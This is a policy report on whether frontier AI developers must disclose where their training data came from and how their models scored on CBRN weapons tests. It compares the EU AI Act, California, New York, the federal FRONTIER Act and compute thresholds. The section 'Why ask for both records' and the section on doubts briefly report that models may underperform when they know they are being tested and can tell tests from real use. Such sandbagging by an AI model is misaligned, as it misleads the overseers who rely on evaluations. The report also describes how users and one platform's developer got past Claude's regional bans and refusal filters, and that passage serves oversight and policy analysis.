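# Mandatory disclosure of training-data provenance and CBRN evaluation results by frontier AI developers

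## Why regulators might want training-data records and CBRN test results

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can help with scientific work, and governments worry that the same ability could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Developers have two kinds of records relevant to this worry, one describing the data used to train a model and the other describing tests of whether the model could help make such a weapon. Governments and the public mostly learn only what developers choose to publish, although laws in the European Union and California now require some disclosure.

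### How developers make a frontier model

Developers first collect text, images, computer code and other material, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates, discard some harmful or low-quality content and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, software adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model predicts this material well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

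Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Developers train it further on selected examples, reward the outputs they want and penalise those they do not, including answers to dangerous questions. They alternate training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. A growing share of the data at this stage is synthetic, meaning that an AI model produced it rather than people or instruments. In one common method, distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers continue to update the model after release. A commercial model's training data therefore consists of datasets from several stages, some of them generated by other models.

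An outsider cannot recover this history from the finished model. The weights store what the model has learned in a highly distributed form, and researchers usually cannot trace an answer back to its source. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a passage and never reproduce it, so failure to recite a text is weak evidence that the model was not trained on it. Reciting a text does not prove that the model was trained on it either, because models have completed passages word for word that were not in their training data. Someone who already suspects a particular document can run statistical tests for it, but such tests cannot show that a developer's list of sources is complete, since that would require knowing what else to look for. Some facts, such as whether a supplier had permission to sell a dataset, leave no trace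 in the weights.

The developer has the contracts, filtering code and test logs, and has reasons to keep them private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that protecting intellectual property, competitive position and model security is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but adds that secrecy can also hide bad practice.

### What the two records describe

Training-data provenance means where training data came from, how and when the developer obtained them, and what the developer did to them before training. The last part matters for weapons risk because a developer may have filtered out texts on weapons-related biology before pretraining, only before post-training, or not at all, and a customer might not be able to tell which.

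A CBRN evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone develop or use a CBRN weapon. In some evaluations, the model answers a set of questions and testers score its answers against those of human experts. Others measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. If 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with only an internet connection, and 45 of another 100 complete it with the model as well, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The same model might give trained virologists no uplift, because nearly all of them would complete the task without it. An uplift figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows who took part, what the task was and what tools the comparison group had.

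Testers rarely use real weapons tasks, because studying them could break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers instead use harmless procedures that require similar skills. It is uncertain how well success at these procedures predicts success at weapons work.

### Why biology gets most of the attention

The four kinds of weapon differ in how much of the relevant knowledge is public and how hard the materials are to get. Nuclear weapons are the most restricted, because governments classify much of the design knowledge and guard the material. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, involves little secret knowledge. The main obstacle is getting access to the radioactive sources, which hospitals and industry hold under licence. Chemical weapons draw on a large public literature and on substances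 that often have ordinary industrial uses, but they are subject to treaties and export controls.

Scientists openly publish research on dangerous pathogens because vaccines and treatments depend on it, but misuse of that knowledge could have unusually large consequences because a living agent can multiply and spread. Many pathogens also occur in nature. States do control access to some dangerous materials. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a United States programme that registers organisations holding listed pathogens and toxins, inspects them and checks the backgrounds of key staff. It also describes a national registry of products that contain nuclear material. These controls cover materials and the people who handle them, but not expertise, some of which a model trained on the open literature might supply.

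The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which o3, a 2025 model from OpenAI, did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The evidence on uplift, meaning how much a model improves what people can do, is more mixed. Early studies, which used few participants and models that are now out of date, found small effects or none, while a later one found substantial help on substitute tasks. Chemical evaluations have had less attention than biological ones, and the report has no section on radiological or nuclear risk.

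State secrecy also affects who can run a test. A private company may not lawfully hold the classified facts needed to check answers to nuclear questions, so a serious nuclear evaluation probably needs government staff, and its results may be classified from the start. In biology most of the facts are public, but a detailed test report may still contain many information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm.

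### The misuse account of September 2026

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, an account of misuse it had disrupted since December 2025. It includes five cases in which researchers used, or tried to use, Claude for work on viruses or toxins that could have supported biological weapons development. Several had hidden their location to get around a ban on service in their region. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but in one case the operators were back within days.

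The safeguards worked better in some cases than in others. In one, automated filters blocked the initial requests, but the platform's developer later routed sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. In another, the filters limited a researcher to the weakest Claude models, which gave mostly clerical help. In a third, a recent model drafted a full grant application in about an hour. The filters did little to impede the toxin work in the last two cases because the company had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop specialists doing research with medical uses.

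Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm or present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. It withheld the names of institutions and countries, and outsiders cannot check its description of its own customers. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reported for the Associated Press that the company was then planning to sell shares to the public, which gives it an interest in how its safety work looks. Even so, the account is good evidence that specialists in sensitive fields want help from frontier models and will go to some trouble to get it. Refused questions were also diverted to other companies' models, and a regulator who hears only from the most forthcoming company does not learn what those models can do.

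The account also shows that a bare test result is easy to misread. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger CBRN safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a level of concern. In 2026 the company wrote that tests had clearly put the same model well below the level at which it could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The statements are compatible because the 2026 one concerns a more demanding threshold, helping people who are already experts. A regulator told only that the model had "passed" could not have known which threshold the developer meant.

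### Why ask for both records

A training-data record helps explain why a model performed as it did under certain test conditions, and sometimes changes what the result means. A low score on a biology test may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that post-training taught it to refuse, or that it underperformed because it was being tested, which researchers have seen in experiments. The model is more likely to lack the knowledge if the developer filtered the relevant texts out of the pretraining data. If the developer filtered nothing and relied on refusals, the ability may still be there for anyone who can remove the safeguards, as users of openly downloadable models often can. A model with a high score may be repeating answers because it saw the test questions during training, and Shen and colleagues note that ruling this out requires facts about how the developer processed its data.

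The case for training-data records is stronger when models are trained on synthetic data. Anthropic found that a model trained on a frontier model's outputs can gain dangerous capabilities even when those outputs contain little about biology or cyberattacks. A tester would then find a capability with no obvious source. If the records named the frontier model, investigators would at least know where to look.

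*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a study of what outside testers need, supports pairing training-data records with CBRN test results. It concludes that disclosing training data helps testers infer which dangerous capabilities a model may have learned, but increases the risk to intellectual property and security.

The other reason is that training and test details are easier to record at the time than to reconstruct later. Web pages change, data suppliers close and the engineers who chose a filter setting move to other firms. Developers also withdraw old models; one of the researchers in the September cases changed models after Claude Sonnet 4 was deprecated. Nobody is likely to repeat a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars to find out what went into it. This argument is based on how the industry works rather than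 on documented losses.

### Two doubts

One objection to requiring training-data records is that capability tests are enough. Harm comes from what a model can do, whatever data it was trained on, and a developer can change a model's behaviour in post-training without touching the original data. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Data records are also bulky and commercially sensitive. On this view, a regulator should spend its effort on better tests.

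The strength of that view depends on how good the tests are. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain dangerous AI, warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and are hard to translate into a level of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that outsiders have reportedly drawn more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had shown. These are good reasons to want a second source of evidence, but whether data records would be a useful one depends on how closely particular data shape particular abilities.

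The other doubt is that disclosure changes little when the recipient has no power to act on it. Shen and colleagues cite food labels as a warning. In random samples from 1994, the United States Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped such sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI regulators may be in a weaker position. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which officials need facts about a model to show that the law covers it, but cannot compel disclosure of those facts until they have shown that it does.

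Voluntary promises do not guarantee that regulators will get training-data records or CBRN test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a framework in which the developer says it will "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, which leaves the developer to decide what is relevant.

Food labels are an imperfect comparison because they work, if at all, by changing what shoppers buy, and most of the possible victims of a biological weapon are not the model's customers. A duty to disclose CBRN test results has to work through officials who can order more tests, demand better safeguards or delay a release, so the lack of enforcement powers is a more serious objection than the public's failure to read disclosures.

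### Who receives the records, and when

A disclosure rule can require developers to report to three audiences. The public, including journalists and academics, can compare developers and notice false statements. A regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office, can demand more detail and keep it confidential. A small group of government scientists and outside experts, all with security clearance, can see material too dangerous for ordinary regulatory files.

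*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share details of data collection and filtering only with governments, because those details are commercially sensitive. Test results would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports. These access rules may need adjusting for CBRN information, since a general description of data sources could be safe to publish, while the questions and answers from a biology test may be suitable only for people with clearance.

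There are also three moments at which a duty can apply:

- **Before release.** Officials can still prevent harm, but the developer may not have finished post-training, and its staff may already be using the model internally. McKernon and colleagues favour this moment. They propose a confidential government registry that would hold data provenance and evaluation results together, with the developer confirming or correcting its entries twice a year.
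- **At release.** The record can describe the product that people will actually use, and the developer can publish part of it in the model report, the document that sets out a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.
- **On demand afterwards.** Investigators can ask precise questions once something has gone wrong. They will get answers only if the developer had to keep the records from the start.

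## What current and proposed laws require

American lawmakers have treated training data and weapons risk as separate subjects, and California has a law on each. Congress has considered several bills on frontier AI but enacted none. The European Union's AI Act covers both training data and weapons risk, and requires developers to have the relevant documents ready for the European Commission's AI Office.

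### The first federal duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It created the first US reporting duty for developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to produce CBRN weapons. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report:

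- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that work from theft or interference
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use. This interim requirement did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it applied only to tests that companies had chosen to run.

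The order did not require companies to describe their training data, but it commissioned a National Academies study whose topics were to include the security implications of training models on pathogen data that the government held or funded.

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used its powers to compel reports from developers. On 11 September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to tell it each quarter whether they were training a covered model or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The topics followed those in the order, with an added category for other information about a model's safety, reliability or national security risks. Officials could have used that category to ask about training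 data, but companies would not have had to prepare a record of it in advance. Wilful failure to answer would have been an offence under the Defense Production Act, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, and the proposal never took effect. He could end the duty without going to Congress because it rested on an executive order.

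### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the main law that covers both training-data provenance and CBRN evaluation results. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, with some exemptions for open-source models, and imposes two duties concerning training data.

The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, using the AI Office's template, which has no section on weapons risk. According to the Act's preamble, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights.

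The other duty is to keep a technical file and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI of the Act requires the file to include the type and provenance of the data, how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it, and what steps the developer took to detect unsuitable sources. For the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", the file must also contain evaluation results and, where applicable, a description of adversarial testing. Few other provisions come as close to the duty that this report concerns, because the same file covers both data provenance and test results. A drafter elsewhere could start from its wording.

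Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, carry out and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article does not mention CBRN weapons, although the preamble does. The detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by the model-testing organisation METR, lists four risks that signatories must assess: CBRN capabilities, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

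Signatories send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, although the Code allows a short delay in some circumstances. This report is confidential, unlike the public model report, or system card. It sets out the developer's risk assessment, evaluation results, safeguards and reasons for releasing the model, and describes at a high level how the developer trained the model and on what data. The Code gives data filtering as an example of a safeguard, so a developer that relied on filtering to reduce CBRN risk should describe it in the same document as its test results. Signatories publish a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

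The Code's rules for testers also connect the two records. As Kodama and Chen explain, both the developer's own evaluation teams and independent external evaluators should have adequate documentation of the model, which may include its training data and earlier test results. Because of the word "may", a developer could argue that a short description of the data is enough, even if the tester wants to search the data itself.

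OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show how they do so, for instance by comparing their measures with those in the Code. The Commission warns in its guidelines that these companies may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

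The AI Office will receive limited information. Providers must submit the technical file only if the office requests it, and the data description in the Model Report can be brief. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### California's two laws

Assembly Bill 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to Californians. The developer must post a high-level summary of the system's training datasets on its website, with details such as their sources, any copyrighted material or personal information in them, and whether the developer used synthetic data. It must update the summary when it substantially modifies the system.

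AB 2013 does not mention weapons or dangerous capabilities. It does require developers to state whether they cleaned or modified the datasets and why, which could be useful to a biosecurity official. A developer that removed weapons-related biology would arguably have to disclose this, but a sentence about removing "harmful content" might be enough, and it would not reveal what the filter missed.

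The Act contains no penalty of its own. California's Attorney General would probably have to enforce it under the state's general unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The Act exempts systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and made available only to a federal body. xAI has challenged the Act in federal court.

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks to include a model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a report summarising its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role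 of outside evaluators.

Large developers must give the state's Office of Emergency Services information that the public does not receive. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office. Kodama and Chen quote the penalty provision, which sets a maximum of $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, does not report an incident or violates its own framework.

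SB 53 could cover training data indirectly, through a developer's own framework, although it does not require developers to list data sources or describe filtering. If a large developer writes in its framework that it will filter dangerous biology from pretraining data, that promise becomes enforceable, and an investigator would need data records to check whether the company kept it. A cautious company might respond by promising less, which is a weakness of any law under which developers can be fined for breaking commitments they wrote themselves.

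### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but with faster incident reporting and more detailed frameworks required. These additions concern risk management and do not include an inventory of training data. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that registration for large developers had already opened.

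Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

### The FRONTIER Act text of July 2026

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, text of 22 July 2026), which would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports and write the detailed rules. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

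#### What developers would report

Section 4 contains most of the disclosure duties. Large frontier developers would have to publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which they consider a capability dangerous, how they test for such capabilities, and how the results affect decisions to release a model or use it internally. When deploying a new or substantially modified model, a frontier developer would have to publish each catastrophic-risk assessment it conducted under its framework, along with the results. Large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of risks from internal use at least every three months, or on another agreed schedule.

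Under these provisions, every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model, but only large ones must have a framework. A smaller frontier developer without a framework could argue that it has no assessments "pursuant to" one, and therefore no CBRN results to publish. A drafter who wants results from smaller developers should require the assessment directly.

The definition of catastrophic risk could also leave out some biological risks. It covers a model that gives weapons-related "assistance that is not publicly available", if this could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. It excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form. A model that draws only on published biology may still be dangerous, because it selects the relevant facts and corrects a user's mistakes. A developer could argue that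 such help adds nothing to what is already public, and a regulator could reply that tailored troubleshooting is not available anywhere else. It would be better to settle the point in the definition. SB 53 has a similar exclusion for public information, although its main test is whether the assistance is expert-level.

The penalty for breaking section 4 would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and catastrophic-risk reports and bring cases themselves. A false statement in the report on a model would break the law only if the developer made it knowingly, and reasonable statements made in good faith would be exempt.

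#### Whether any section asks for training data

None of the nine sections requires a developer to disclose its training data. The report on each model covers its languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but not its data. The registration statement that large developers would file covers ownership, addresses and contacts.

Section 5 offers an indirect route to training-data records. It would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which could request all records "reasonably necessary" for its assessment. Those could include filtering logs or dataset lists. The developer would not have to create such records, and the five-year retention requirement would cover only those that supported an assessment report. Section 5 would also let the Under Secretary add items by regulation to the report a developer files after each assessment. A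 future official could use this power to require data records from these few companies without a new Act.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the Secretary's order provided otherwise, it would also apply to any later model trained "in substantial part" on the first model's outputs, weights or internal representations. To identify those later models, officials would need to know what developers had trained them on, including which model had produced any synthetic data. Section 8 would be hard to enforce without records of this, which the Act does not require anyone to keep. Violating an order could bring the heaviest penalties in the Act, up to $10 million per day and, for a wilful violation, ten years in prison.

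The phrase "training data" appears only in section 9, which would limit state laws. States could not impose new obligations on developers to disclose information about training where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk, or require them to provide access to training data for an audit of such risks. A state data law written for copyright or consumer protection would have a better chance of surviving. A state might therefore be able to ask where a model's training data came from to protect novelists, but not to investigate weapons risk.

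### Bills in Congress in December 2026

The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was still pending there in early September, according to LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026). Later that month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

Trahan has since rewritten the bill. On 19 November her office released a section-by-section summary of the new version in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Obernolte was not a formal sponsor of the revised bill, although Trahan was still talking to him.

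The newer proposals give the government more control over release:

- **The MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced it on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent verification organisations for testing.
- **The SAFE AI Act.** This is a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Their outline came out on 19 November with the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

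All three proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. None would override stronger state laws, which reverses section 9 of the July text and would leave states free to require data records for weapons risk. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but note that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Under that draft, government evaluators could test a model themselves and would depend less on the developer's account of its results.

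A 2023 bill, H.R. 6881, would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure standards for foundation models. It had the same name as H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. The standards would have covered the sources of training data and the precautions developers took with high-risk questions, including those about biological and chemical synthesis. The 2023 bill was mainly about transparency for consumers and copyright holders, and disclosing precautions is a weaker requirement than disclosing CBRN test results. Its structure is still useful because one agency would have set disclosure standards for both training data and high-risk uses.

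Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as in effect a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A president can act quickly through policy of this kind, but a successor could drop it as easily as President Trump dropped Executive Order 14110.

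### The duties compared

The table sets out the main duties. The federal bill appears in its July 2026 form because that text is complete.

| Law and status | Training data | CBRN risk | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | No duty | Results of red-team tests, including any on biological weapons | Commerce Department | $10,000 fine, one year in prison, or both, under the Defense Production Act |
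| EU AI Act, Article 53 (in force) | Public summary, plus a technical file on provenance and filtering | Evaluation results in the technical file, for models with systemic risk | Public for the summary, AI Office on request for the file | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, through the Code of Practice (in force) | High-level description in the confidential Model Report | Risk assessment, test results and safeguards | AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | As for Article 53 |
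| California AB 2013 (in force) | High-level summary of datasets | No duty | Public | None in the Act itself |
| California SB 53 (in force) | No duty | Framework, summaries of assessments and results, and summaries on internal use | Public, and the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No duty | Similar to SB 53, with a more detailed framework | Public and a state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
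| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (not enacted) | No duty | Framework, assessments and results, and summaries on internal use | Public, the Under Secretary and state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day |

### The gap between data laws and safety laws

The gap in the American laws exists because their drafters were addressing different problems. AB 2013 helps authors, publishers and consumers learn whether a company used their work or personal information, a purpose for which a list of sources is useful but a biology test score is not. The safety laws address what a model can do and how a company manages the danger, so their drafters concentrated on assessments and incidents and left developers to decide whether training data affected the results.

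In California, a developer that removes virology papers before pretraining might mention on its AB 2013 page that it cleaned its data, then disclose its model's low score on a biology test in its SB 53 report. Neither law requires the developer to explain whether the filtering caused the low score. If it later restored some of the papers during post-training for a version sold to drug researchers, readers would have to work out from these two public documents, written for different purposes, whether the old test result still applied.

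In the EU, the AI Office could request the technical file and read both parts together. It would have a legal basis for asking when the filtering took place, whether the developer later restored the papers and which version the testers used. The Act does not guarantee a useful answer, because Annex XI was not written as a biosecurity checklist and a developer could describe its curation in general terms.

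American drafters could close much of the gap with a short amendment to a safety law. It could require developers to identify, with each CBRN evaluation result, the model version tested, the data record for that version, and any filtering meant to reduce CBRN capability. The full data record could stay with the regulator. This would be less work for developers than a separate reporting system, particularly if they already keep an EU technical file.

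### Enforcement so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider that breaks the rules, refuses access for an evaluation, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

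The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, had found supervision very cooperative before August. He takes the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. He has a commercial interest in companies taking the requests seriously, but his account of their timing and subject comes from direct experience.

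The requests show that the AI Office is using its powers, but not how closely it examines the answers. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Whistleblowers could be especially important for data records, since an engineer who worked on a dataset may be the only person outside management who knows that its description is false.

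Staffing may limit how much the office can check. The Commission reported in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants as well as technical experts. They also work on research and innovation policy, so far fewer are available to examine a CBRN evaluation or a filtering method. The Commission can bring in outside experts, but they would need to understand both biology and model training, and some of the material would have to be handled securely.

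## Which developers and models to cover, and when

A disclosure law has to define which developers and models it covers and when the duty begins. Most drafters start with a number that a company can calculate itself, such as its revenue or the computing power it used in training. These measures capture the largest general-purpose models fairly well but can miss a small model trained on dangerous biological data.

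### Thresholds based on computing power

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. American texts generally set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Executive Order 14110 also had a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but this lapsed with the order.

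Regulators like compute because it combines the size of the model and of its dataset in one figure, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this reason, but also acknowledge that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Developers can make the estimate before training starts because they have to reserve the chips in advance.

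*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in compute thresholds. Regulators rely on companies' self-reported figures, and no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check them. A developer may also stay below a threshold by distilling a stronger model, fine-tuning an existing one or splitting the training between organisations. Compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold about every 20 months, so a threshold that covers only a few leading models today could cover many ordinary ones within a few years.

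Better training methods cause the opposite problem by letting developers reach the same ability with less compute. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, so officials could not respond if smaller models became dangerous. The European Commission can adjust its threshold, add other indicators such as benchmark scores, and designate an individual general-purpose model that falls below 10²⁵.

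### Thresholds based on money

The FRONTIER Act would add two financial tiers. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "very large" developer is one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. California's SB 53 uses only revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year.

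Officials can check revenue and spending against company accounts, and thresholds based on them spare start-ups the heaviest duties. However, the FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large only if it meets both tests. A laboratory that spent $4 billion of investors' money on training but had no revenue yet would fall outside both tiers. Requiring developers to meet only one test would close this gap, but it would also bring in companies with high revenue and modest AI spending. Revenue and spending indicate how much reporting a company can handle, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. They are therefore better suited to deciding how much a developer must report than whether it must report at all.

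### A small model with sensitive data

Suppose a company with 15 employees trains a model on viral genetic sequences and laboratory measurements of how changes to a virus affect its behaviour. The model has 1 billion parameters and trains on 200 billion tokens, the small units into which developers divide data. Training takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Renting the chips would probably cost a few thousand dollars. The company has had $3 million in revenue and spent $5 million on AI over three years.

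| Test | Threshold | The virus model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations, broad training data and general output | About 83,000 times too small, with narrow data and output |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | About 8,300 times too small |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ operations, and generates language, or images or video from text | About 83 times too small, and generates genetic sequences |
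| Executive Order 14110, biological models (revoked) | More than 10²³ operations, mainly biological sequence data | Right kind of data, but about 83 times too small |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | $3 million and $5 million |

The company would have no duty under any of these tests. A large company that trained a customer-service chatbot with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have to report under the FRONTIER Act, even if it had removed all virology from the training data. Lowering the compute threshold far enough to cover the virus model would also cover a great many harmless models.

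### Biological models and the EU AI Act

Lawyers and biosecurity researchers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers specialised biological models. Much of the argument concerns ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's family of models for predicting and designing proteins. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, puts the training compute of ESM3-large at about 10²⁴ operations, above the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. The question is whether a model that produces protein sequences "generates language".

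Hopkins, who advises on health security policy at Johns Hopkins University, argues that it does, because the guidelines never specify human language. She also points to an exception in the guidelines for models that don't meet the usual criterion but can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. She thinks the AI Office could settle the matter by publishing a clarification.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, also want ESM3 covered but conclude that the current guidelines suggest it is out of scope. The guidelines explain the language criterion by the ability to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they list models of "physical systems" as an example of out-of-scope models. Their reading of the current text seems the better one. Even if ESM3 counted as a general-purpose model, it would fall below the 10²⁵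 threshold, so the Commission would have to designate it before the duty to evaluate CBRN risk applied. The Act's criteria for designation do mention biological sequences.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies:

- designate ESM3 under a broader reading of "general-purpose"
- revise the guidelines, which the Commission can do alone
- amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose
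- use other laws, such as export controls or the proposed Biotech Act.

They prefer using the first two together because both are quick. An amendment would take longer, but it would not depend on reading "general" more broadly than usual.

None of the compute-based fixes deals well with the publicly downloadable version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb above, one pass through the family's 771 billion training tokens would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, well below 10²³. Treating protein sequences as language would therefore cover the large model, which the company offers only through a filtered online service, but could leave out the smaller one, which nobody can recall.

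It is uncertain how much risk these models add. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they describe their ratings as subjective and did not test them. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase real-world risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that somebody still has to make and test an AI-generated design, and that it may not work.

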